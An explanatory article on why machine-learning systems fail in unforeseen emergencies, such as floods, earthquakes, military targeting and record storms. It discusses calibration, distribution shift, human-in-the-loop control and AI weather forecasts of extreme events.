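# AI in emergencies: why it fails on the unforeseen, the danger of automated military reactions, and what human control can do

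## What makes an emergency hard for a system that learned from past cases?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today rely on machine learning, in which a computer works out the system's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. Hospitals, carmakers, weather services and armed forces use such systems to recognise dangers, predict their course and sometimes act on them. An emergency is a rare situation in which a wrong or late response does serious harm and there is little time to correct it. Machine learning needs examples, and emergencies provide few. People still build systems for emergencies because that is when a fast machine would be most useful.

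### Learning from ten quiet years

In an invented example, a town lies below a small reservoir, and the water authority wants a computer to operate the dam's gates. The authority has ten years of hourly records, about 87,600 in all. Each gives the rainfall, the inflow, the water level and the gate opening that the duty engineer chose. A learning program starts with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers. It computes an opening for one record, compares it with the engineer's choice, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the records. The result is a rule that gives a gate opening for any set of readings, including readings that nobody has ever taken in that valley.

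The controller's training distribution is the range of cases in those records and how often each occurs. Suppose the ten years were ordinary, with a single spell of high water that lasted 36 hours. The training distribution then contains many cases of light rain and almost none of flooding. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it meets in use. A single case unlike those in the training distribution is called an out-of-distribution case. The formula returns an opening for such a case just as readily as it does for an ordinary wet day.

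Many systems attach a probability to each answer, which engineers call confidence. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Engineers can check calibration only against cases they have. If ten years of weather records include many days of drizzle but almost no floods, engineers can check the system's confidence about drizzle well, but can hardly check its confidence about floods.

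The usual way of scoring a system makes this easy to overlook. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), which deals with navigation systems that learn from web videos, writes the average error as a sum over kinds of situation:

R = Σ p(z) · r(z)

In this formula, p(z) is how often situation z occurs and r(z) is the system's average error in it. If the dam's controller misses the right opening by 2 cm in ordinary hours and by 150 cm in the 36 hours of high water, its average error is 2.06 cm. The flood hours add only about 0.06 cm because they make up 0.04% of the record. An engineer who looks only at the average would therefore think the controller excellent. The learning program is designed to lower that average, and getting the flood right would barely change it. Designers can give rare records extra weight, which helps the controller handle the 36 hours in the archive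 but not a flood that is missing from it.

### Why the records hold so few emergencies

The most obvious reason is that emergencies are rare. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes collisions, near-misses and extreme cut-ins as "exceedingly sparse" in the logs of real driving. Standard benchmarks also often contain too few of the situations that carry most of the risk. A developer may therefore have too few examples to train the system to respond correctly, or to discover in testing that it doesn't.

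Emergencies also differ from one another, some more than others. Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who study crisis leadership at Harvard, call most emergencies "routine", including house fires and most hurricanes, because fire brigades and health services have met them many times and can plan for the next. LoBianco reports that they reserve the word "crisis" for events that are largely novel because of their extreme scale, a hazard without precedent, or several emergencies happening at once. Their distinction concerns human organisations, but it also applies to learned systems, since a system trained on thousands of house fires may do well at the next one.

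An emergency tends to change many conditions together. A storm over the reservoir brings record inflow, and it also cuts the power, jams a gate with driftwood and washes away the upstream gauge. In the ten quiet years, that gauge read zero on dry days. Now it reads zero because the storm destroyed it, and the controller may respond as if the weather were dry. If a jammed gate and a dead gauge each occur independently on one day in a hundred, they coincide about once in 27 years, so a ten-year record would probably contain no example. A great storm causes both, which makes them far more likely to coincide, but a record without great storms doesn't show this link.

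One response is to generate the missing cases artificially. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of methods for generating artificial data on extreme events, presents these methods as a way to get enough examples when real ones are scarce. The driving survey is more cautious. It notes that a generator steered towards dangerous situations may keep producing the same narrow set of them, and that artificial examples can damage calibration unless engineers filter and test them. Even with more data and better filtering, somebody has to think of a kind of flood before a computer can generate examples of it.

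Varied practice helps. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) examines an AI coordinator for a firefighting fleet that learned its tactics by reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a score. Training on a single scenario could leave it brittle, and the paper infers that a system trained in forgiving conditions has little need to learn tactics that work in harsher ones. A coordinator trained on more than one scenario did significantly better than every other policy across the pooled tests. It still failed in some missions, which the paper attributes largely to fires that had outgrown the fleet and that perhaps no tactics could have contained. A bad outcome in an emergency is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision unless someone has assessed what a good decision could have achieved.

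### New, fast and final

A lack of examples is only part of what makes emergencies hard. The dam case involves three difficulties, each of which can arise without the others.

An emergency may be unlike any case in the system's training data. For example, a drought may take a reservoir below every level in the ten-year record that its controller learned from, so the controller's rule for such levels is guesswork. But because the water falls over months, the engineers have time to track the level, argue about it and take over the gates by hand, so the poor rule does little harm.

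An emergency may leave little time to act. Every summer a few cloudbursts send a surge down the valley within 25 minutes. The controller learned from dozens of these, and it outperforms a duty engineer who first has to wake up and find the gauges. A familiar, fast-moving danger is the best case for an automated reaction, meaning an action that a system takes or sets in motion without a fresh human decision. For some dangers, an automated reaction is the only option. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to approve an earthquake alert before it goes out.

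The action may also be irreversible. Suppose a water authority wants to drain a third of a reservoir to repair the wall. The operation is familiar and there is a week to decide, but the water will not return before winter. Sensible precautions are to pause, require a second signature, and release the water in small steps, checking the gauges after each.

The great flood combines all these difficulties. Inflow is double the record, the water will top the dam in forty minutes, and fully opening the gates will send a wave through the lower streets of the town. The precautions now conflict. A pause and a second signature would use up the forty minutes. Automation saves that time but leaves the decision to a rule based on almost no floods. Opening the gates in small steps lets the engineers learn from each release but may open them too late. More varied training data would improve the rule but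 would not give the engineers more time.

### False alarms and misses

A system that watches for danger can err in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, as when the gates open and flood the fields below but the storm passes to the north, or it can miss a real danger and fail to react. The balance between these errors usually depends on a threshold, such as a rule to open the gates once the estimated chance of a flood passes some value. With a lower threshold, the controller catches more real floods but also opens the gates unnecessarily more often, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect. Better forecasts can reduce both errors at once, but for any given forecast, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

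Forecasts also have limits, which can be severe in earthquake warning. Minson and colleagues imagined a warning system with perfect information about an earthquake's size and position the moment it begins. The only uncertainty left is how hard the ground will shake at the user's location, which varies around the best prediction by about a factor of two. If a user wants a warning of any shaking above 10% of the acceleration of gravity, the system sends no alert when the predicted shaking is 5%, yet by the paper's formula about one such earthquake in six will exceed 10%. When the prediction is 20%, the system sends an alert, and about one in six will stay below 10%.

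Errors in either direction are equally likely, but weak earthquakes vastly outnumber strong ones, so misses are more common than false alarms. In a simulation of 10 million earthquakes across California, with the alert threshold at 20% of gravity, 63% of the outcomes were misses, 25% were correct alerts and the remaining 12% were false alarms. These percentages exclude the enormous number of earthquakes for which the system rightly sent no alert. They also assume an ideal system, whereas a real one has to estimate the earthquake and can suffer technical faults. The paper recommends that users who can tolerate false alarms take alerts for much weaker shaking than the kind that does damage.

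Whether that advice suits another system depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If opening the gates needlessly costs the valley 1 million and a flood that the controller misses costs 49 million, opening them has the lower expected cost once the chance of a flood exceeds one in fifty. Ducking under a table for nothing does little harm, so many false alarms are acceptable in earthquake alerts. The choice is harder for an air defence system, because a false alarm may lead it to shoot down the wrong aircraft and a miss may let a missile through. The calculation also needs a reliable probability, and for floods the ten quiet years do not provide one.

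### What the machine does when nobody answers

A threshold determines what a system does with an estimate. Designers must also choose a default action for when the estimate is uncertain or a person doesn't respond. Some systems can hand a case to a person instead of deciding it, which researchers call deferral, but they still need a default action until the person responds.

There are three options for the dam's gates. Leaving them where they are is sensible if a gauge has failed on a dry day, but dangerous if the reservoir is filling. Opening them fully protects the dam but may flood the town if the river below is already high. Closing them protects the town only until water flows over the top of the dam.

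For driverless cars, the common default action is to slow down, pull over if possible and stop. The industry calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is the least risky state available in the situation and not necessarily a safe one. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including flash ice and combinations of events that designers either failed to imagine or ruled out as too improbable. Stopping also relies on an assumption, identified by Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) in *When Stopping Fails*, that everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary vehicle, which an ambulance behind it in a narrow street cannot do.

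Where a car stops also matters. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares a car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic with a car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer. Both may stop in a traffic lane. The first car could do nothing else, but the second could have reached the shoulder if its automation had still worked. The post counts the second stop as a failure of the automation, even though the damaged system could do no better. Otherwise, "minimal risk" would mean whatever state a system reached, and no system could fall short of it.

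Weapons pose the same problem, with more at stake whether the system acts or not. A missile defence that holds fire when its operator does not answer will spare a passing airliner but will also fail to stop a missile. Designers can choose a good default action for a known type of emergency, but they have to choose it in advance, and the system will also apply it to types they did not foresee.

### In, on and out of the loop

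People usually describe human control over such machines by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time.

Each arrangement has a default action when the person does not respond. If the duty engineer at the dam faints while she is in the loop, the controller's proposal to open the gates gets no approval and they stay shut. If she is on the loop, the gates open because nobody presses the stop button. Putting a person in the loop therefore guards against unwanted action but risks delay, and putting them on the loop does the opposite. A lack of time can also turn one arrangement into another. If the engineer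 needs ten minutes to understand an alarm and the gates finish moving in four, she is out of the loop, regardless of her official role.

The three labels come largely from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out versions of them for robotic weapons, and treated a weapon under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop. The labels overlap with the term "autonomous weapon", which means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition doesn't require AI, and it covers both land mines and weapons with a human on the loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject also used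 "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with and without a supervisor, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, noted in 2013.

None of the three is an agreed legal category, as Outlook India notes in a report on a Russian drone strike. The report adds that the real degree of control depends on how the system is designed, how a force deploys it and what chance the operator has to intervene. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* records that lawyers also dispute whether the law of armed conflict requires a human in or on the loop.

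Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends largely on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft and fires an air-to-air missile, which then finds the target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of it for the missile's final approach. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping its distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop these terms, partly because they set no minimum for what the person must contribute, so an engineer who approves an opening half asleep counts as in the loop, just like one who studies the gauges first.

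## Why do trained systems fail on cases unlike their training?

The dam controller's rule may well fail in a great flood, because training corrects the rule only for conditions that appear in the records. An engineer at the dam may then need to correct what the controller does.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), written partly for military readers, illustrates this with a program that fits a curve to 11 measured points, some of them slightly off. The true relation is y = x². Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one and the small measurement errors do little harm. Across a wide gap between two points, it drifts away from the true curve. A more flexible formula could zigzag wildly there. The neural networks behind most current AI, which chain together many layers of simple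 adjustable units, are very flexible. A y value that the fitted curve gives in the gap looks no different from one it gives near measured points.

### Many rules fit the same records

Even when training data is plentiful, more than one rule may fit it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller.

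Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it passes tests on familiar data and fails elsewhere. The usual test can't expose a shortcut, because engineers test on a random part of their records that they kept out of training, and that part contains the same coincidences as the rest. The paper describes a network that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and then relied on how common pneumonia was there. It seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did much worse at hospitals new to it.

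The dam's records could also contain a shortcut. Suppose the 36 hours of high water came during an April thaw. A rule that opens the gates wide in mild April weather would fit those hours as well as a rule that follows the inflow. The two rules would differ only when a great storm arrived in November.

More data removes some coincidences but not all. Even language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can take shortcuts. Stadelmann and colleagues report asking one about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because the boy is his son. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the solution to a well-known riddle with almost the same wording. This is a single answer from an unnamed model, so it doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes.

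### The same training can produce different rules

Besides misleading coincidences, random differences in training can affect how a system handles unfamiliar cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, varying only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

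The fall in the average shows that pixelation was hard for every copy. The wider spread shows that the training photographs did not determine how a network should treat a pixelated image, so the treatment depended on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have used the standard test to find the copy that handled pixelation best.

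A much larger network, first trained on far more images, did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated photographs. Its copies still varied about eight times as much on those as on ordinary photographs. For the water authority, this means two controllers with equal test scores may behave differently in a flood. Routine retraining could also change what the controller does in high water without visibly changing its test results.

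### How large the error can become

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for rules that sort cases into two classes, such as an alarm at the dam that answers only "dangerous" or "safe". Leaving aside a correction for small samples, the limit is:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + d/2 + λ

The term d is the divergence between the old and new distributions. Any two of the available rules may disagree more often on one set of cases than on the other, and d/2 is the largest such difference for any pair. If two rules disagree on 1% of the old cases and 31% of the new ones, and no other pair changes more, then d/2 is 0.30. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the old cases and error on the new ones that any single available rule can achieve.

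Suppose the alarm is wrong on 2% of old cases, and the best single rule is wrong on 0.5% of old cases and 0.5% of new ones. On old cases the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. On new cases they can disagree up to 30 points more often, or 32.5% of the time. The alarm can also be wrong where it agrees with the best rule and both are mistaken, which adds at most 0.5%. The total is the sum of the three terms:

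0.02 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.33

This is an upper limit, so the alarm may be wrong on a third of the new cases or on none of them. The limit applies to an average over many cases, so the chance of error in a particular flood may be higher.

In practice, disagreement between rules can grow by close to the 30 points in the example. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions, a rise of 26 points. These figures don't fit directly into the formula because the networks chose among many classes.

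The limit is hardest to calculate for the emergencies where planners most need it. Engineers can estimate d from readings alone, roughly by training a second program to tell old readings from new ones. The better the program does this, the further apart the distributions are. But this requires readings from the new conditions, and calculating λ also requires the right answers. Before a great flood, the authority has neither. If λ is large, no available rule works well for both drizzle and floods, and collecting more years of drizzle readings will not help.

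### The Air Force's missile test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in the new conditions, while its confidence was 90%.

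The 90% is therefore the program's confidence, not its accuracy before the change. Defense One says only that the program performed well when conditions were perfect. Simpson gave round figures in a talk, without the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the errors. His account is also weak evidence of how often such programs fail. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 65 points, which is far too wide to be due to rounding.

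Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cites, describes the general problem as too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Driverless-car companies can collect more images, but armed forces may have many overhead images and very few from other angles. Chinese or Russian missiles are also harder to photograph than pedestrians.

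### Why confidence can stay high

A network that sorts cases into classes computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, its confidence in the higher-scoring one depends only on the difference g between the scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose the dam's controller must either open the gates or keep them shut, and g = 3x in favour of opening, where x is the height of the water in metres above its usual mark. The confidence is 50% at x = 0, 95.3% at x = 1 and 99.99% at x = 3. If the records end at 1 metre, there is no evidence for the last figure. When the water is 3 metres up, the river below may already be so high that opening the gates would flood the lower streets, but the formula still gives 99.99%. This kind of confidence depends on how far a case is from the boundary between the two answers, not on how far it is from the records.

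Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common family of networks. Their units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero (or, in a variant, shrink them). Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes at a constant rate in any given direction. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. In almost every direction, the highest score's lead over the others then grows in proportion to the distance, and the network's confidence approaches 100%.

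The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. A flood can push inflow some way in that direction, to double its record, but a pixel's brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore trained a network to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle and measured its confidence. On new photographs of these, it was wrong 8.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 94.9%. On photographs of house numbers, its average confidence fell only to 80.0%, even though none of its ten answers could be right.

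Training the network to give low confidence on meaningless noise reduced its average confidence on images of house numbers to 26.3%. On photographs of other everyday objects, the average stayed at 76.4%, the same as with ordinary training. The method worked poorly when unfamiliar images resembled familiar ones, as a new type of missile might resemble an old one.

Good calibration on known cases doesn't guarantee good calibration on new ones. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth, new type. A clinic that checked one copy's confidence on the old cameras would have learned little about how far to trust it on the new one.

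Engineers now have better ways to estimate a system's uncertainty, such as comparing the answers of several networks, and methods for detecting unfamiliar cases. A 2026 review by Stadelmann and colleagues, based on other researchers' work rather than new measurements, concludes that these techniques often need much more computing power and specialist skill, and that many commercial systems lack them. It also concludes that systems with these techniques can still give wrong answers with high confidence.

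### When an enemy chooses the shift

Unlike a storm, an enemy in war tries to create the cases that a system handles worst.

Suppose a program for recognising vehicles is wrong on 2% of vehicles in the open and 40% of those under camouflage nets. If nets appear in 1% of the test images, its average error is 2.38%. An enemy who covers every vehicle raises this to 40% without altering the program. The test average is correct only for the proportion of nets in the test images, which the enemy can change in the field.

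An enemy may jam a system, feed it corrupt data or cause it to misidentify what it sees. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), a talk from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists such attacks alongside unintentional causes of failure, such as training data without unusual scenarios. Camouflage mainly causes missed detections. Decoys cause false alarms, which may use up missiles or draw fire onto the wrong place. Jamming takes away the sensor's data, so the system falls back on its default action.

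Johnson also presents a student's experiment on using a laser to defend a ship against drone swarms. Three learning methods predicted whether the ship would win a simulated battle, and they were right in 77% to 97% of test runs, depending on the method and the ship's tactics. Those percentages apply to the swarms the simulator produced, but an enemy who learned which drones the ship shoots first could send a different kind of swarm.

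In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a network trained to recognize animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 82.5% on images of random noise. When the researchers adjusted the noise to raise that confidence, the average reached 100%. They had full access to the network, which an enemy would normally lack, but an enemy can still try different disguises and see which ones work.

Nets and decoys also take money and time, and the other side can retrain its program once it notices them. A capable enemy would therefore aim for the 40% in the example, but not every enemy would achieve it. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of images is a poor guide to accuracy in war. A trial against people whose job is to fool the system would be a better guide.

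### General models that solve unfamiliar tasks

Much of this evidence comes from image networks from 2018 to 2020, which gave a single immediate answer. The most capable models of 2026 can reason at length, try one approach and switch to another, and solve tasks they have never seen.

The best evidence for this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells and has no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and they kept most of them private so that developers could not train on them. Members of the public solved every game in the set without practice.

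When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and carries its notes from one turn to the next.

Both scores measure efficiency as well as success, so neither is the share of games solved. For each level a system completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as that person gets 1% for the level. Slow success therefore scores almost the same as failure, which probably exaggerates the jump from March to September, though not by enough to account for all of it.

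The harness also affects the score. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain of this kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

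Astra's result on either harness counts against any claim that trained systems can't cope with the unfamiliar. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who called it a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently the model learned. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan its moves. Its skill at investigating unfamiliar games evidently carried over to these games, which were outside its training distribution.

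That skill depends on being able to investigate, and ARC-AGI-3 makes investigation easy. Nothing moves on the grid while the model reasons, and reasoning doesn't count as an action. The first level of each game is deliberately easy and teaches the controls. Games may offer an Undo action that restores the previous state, and ARC Prize stops a system only after it has used five times the human median number of actions for a level. The same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

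An emergency may offer none of these conveniences. At the dam, the water rises while the model computes, a broken gauge may give false readings, and nobody can reverse a flood wave. When actions can't be undone, errors also accumulate, even at a low error rate. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate that a system that is wrong on 5% of images will make at least one mistake in 78.5% of 30-image batches, if the errors are independent. The same calculation would apply to 30 irreversible gate movements.

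ARC-AGI-3 does not show how Astra would perform under time pressure, with faulty readings and only one attempt. Astra's ability to solve levels in few actions is encouraging, because a system that needs fewer trials exposes people to fewer mistakes. But the score averages over whole levels, and a bad first move in a game usually adds only a few actions.

The result is most relevant to emergencies that allow time to test a response. In a slow drought, a general model could open a gate by a few centimetres, watch the gauges for a day and revise its rule, much as Astra did with the games. In the great flood, the first full opening of the gates sends the wave into the lower streets, and anything the model learns from it comes too late to protect the people who live there.

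## How has AI performed in disasters and medical emergencies?

Weather forecasting offers the cleanest test of how well a learned system handles an emergency unlike any in its training data. Archives show which weather the system was trained on, and within days anyone can compare its forecast with what happened. Its forecasts can also be compared with those of a strong older method, the physics-based models that weather services have long relied on. These models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from equations for air, heat and moisture. AI weather models instead learn how one state follows another from roughly four decades of past weather.

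### A model that had never seen a great storm

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast the strongest storms after learning only from weaker ones. They deleted from its training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

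Deleting the strong storms shrank the training data by a quarter. To check whether the smaller dataset would explain any failure, the researchers trained a comparison model on data that lacked a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version because chance affects the result.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The comparison model and a model trained on all the data both forecast this strengthening about a day late, and in nearly all their runs the pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every run of the model trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure then stayed above 980 hPa. The model was in effect forecasting a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was wrong. Even when a run started from a storm stronger than any in its training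 data, the model weakened it towards the range in that data.

An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this, because the model trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on everyday global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

The researchers also trained versions that lacked strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better, forecasting that every test storm in the missing region would intensify and that many would reach pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the model trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although they stayed in the training data throughout and some have equally low pressure. They draw their energy from a different process. FourCastNet could therefore apply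 what it learned from storms in one ocean to those in another, provided that the storms worked in the same way.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of disaster, because training many copies is expensive. A real storm over Dubai in April 2024 suggests that the finding applies more widely. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city. The highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the time and place right but forecast less than 33 mm.

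The training data contained heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers' tests suggested that the models' skill came from those storms. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker rains. They didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms, so this evidence is less direct than the evidence from the cyclone experiment. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the case doesn't show that the AI models were better than the older method.

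### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness across the world's weather. They counted a reading as a record if it was more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 at the same place in the same calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring points.

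One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all 2020 weather, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and made the extremes too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in its training data. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

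Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was not like for like. The AI models in it were trained to minimise squared error, which pushes them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow will reach either 34°C or 42°C with equal probability, and the record is 40°C. The average is 38°C, so even a model that has the odds exactly right will not forecast a record. HRES simulates one possible future, so it may forecast 42°C. If this is right, at least part of the ceiling comes from training the AI models to forecast averages.

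Newer AI models produce a set of different forecasts for the same day, and the spread between them represents the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to struggle with record-breaking weather too, because they learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues tested this on heat over land in 2022. They compared two of the models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. They also included a version of the physics-based set with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services issue.

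| Set of forecasts | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records that occurred for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The ranges in the middle column cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. In the last column, 1 is ideal. The uncorrected physics-based set underestimated the chance of records. The correction removed most of the complete misses but led the set to overestimate that chance. Both AI models predicted records at close to the right frequency, and their probabilities scored better overall than those of either physics-based set.

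The result depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. Weather services estimate past temperatures everywhere by combining measurements with a model. One such estimate for 2022 contained 795,818 record temperatures and another contained 622,799, with only 317,268 in common. The AI models were clearly better on the first estimate, but on the second the physics-based set did better at some forecast lengths. The AI models also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Every AI forecast was too cool for 50–52% of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based set.

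The reply covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't affect the earlier results on cold and wind. It does make it hard to maintain that physics-based models generally beat AI models at forecasting record heat. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether AI models can extrapolate. The experiment that deleted cyclones from the training data is still better evidence on that question, because it compares versions of the same model.

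### Forecasting cyclones in practice

AI models have been better at forecasting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will become. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared recent AI models with the European Centre's set of physics-based forecasts. FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, gave better forecasts of position for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it still underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately.

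A likely reason is that large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and such winds are common in the training data even though great storms are not. Unusual paths can still be hard to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather's forecasts of typhoons from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

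AI forecasts often underestimate a storm's peak winds because the usual training data divides the world into squares about 28 km wide, which blurs the storm's core. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones also learns from a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, in which experts recorded each storm's position, wind speed and size. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. Five days ahead, its average position error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's set of forecasts. The European Centre's forecasts were that accurate only about 3.75 days ahead, so WeatherNext Cyclones gave about 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy.

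WeatherNext Cyclones also improved on wind speed. Three days ahead, its average error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, an American physics-based model built for hurricanes. It did better at rapid intensification too, which means a rise of at least 30 knots within 24 hours and is among the most dangerous things a cyclone can do. Forecasters score such warnings as follows:

score = correct warnings / (correct warnings + false alarms + misses)

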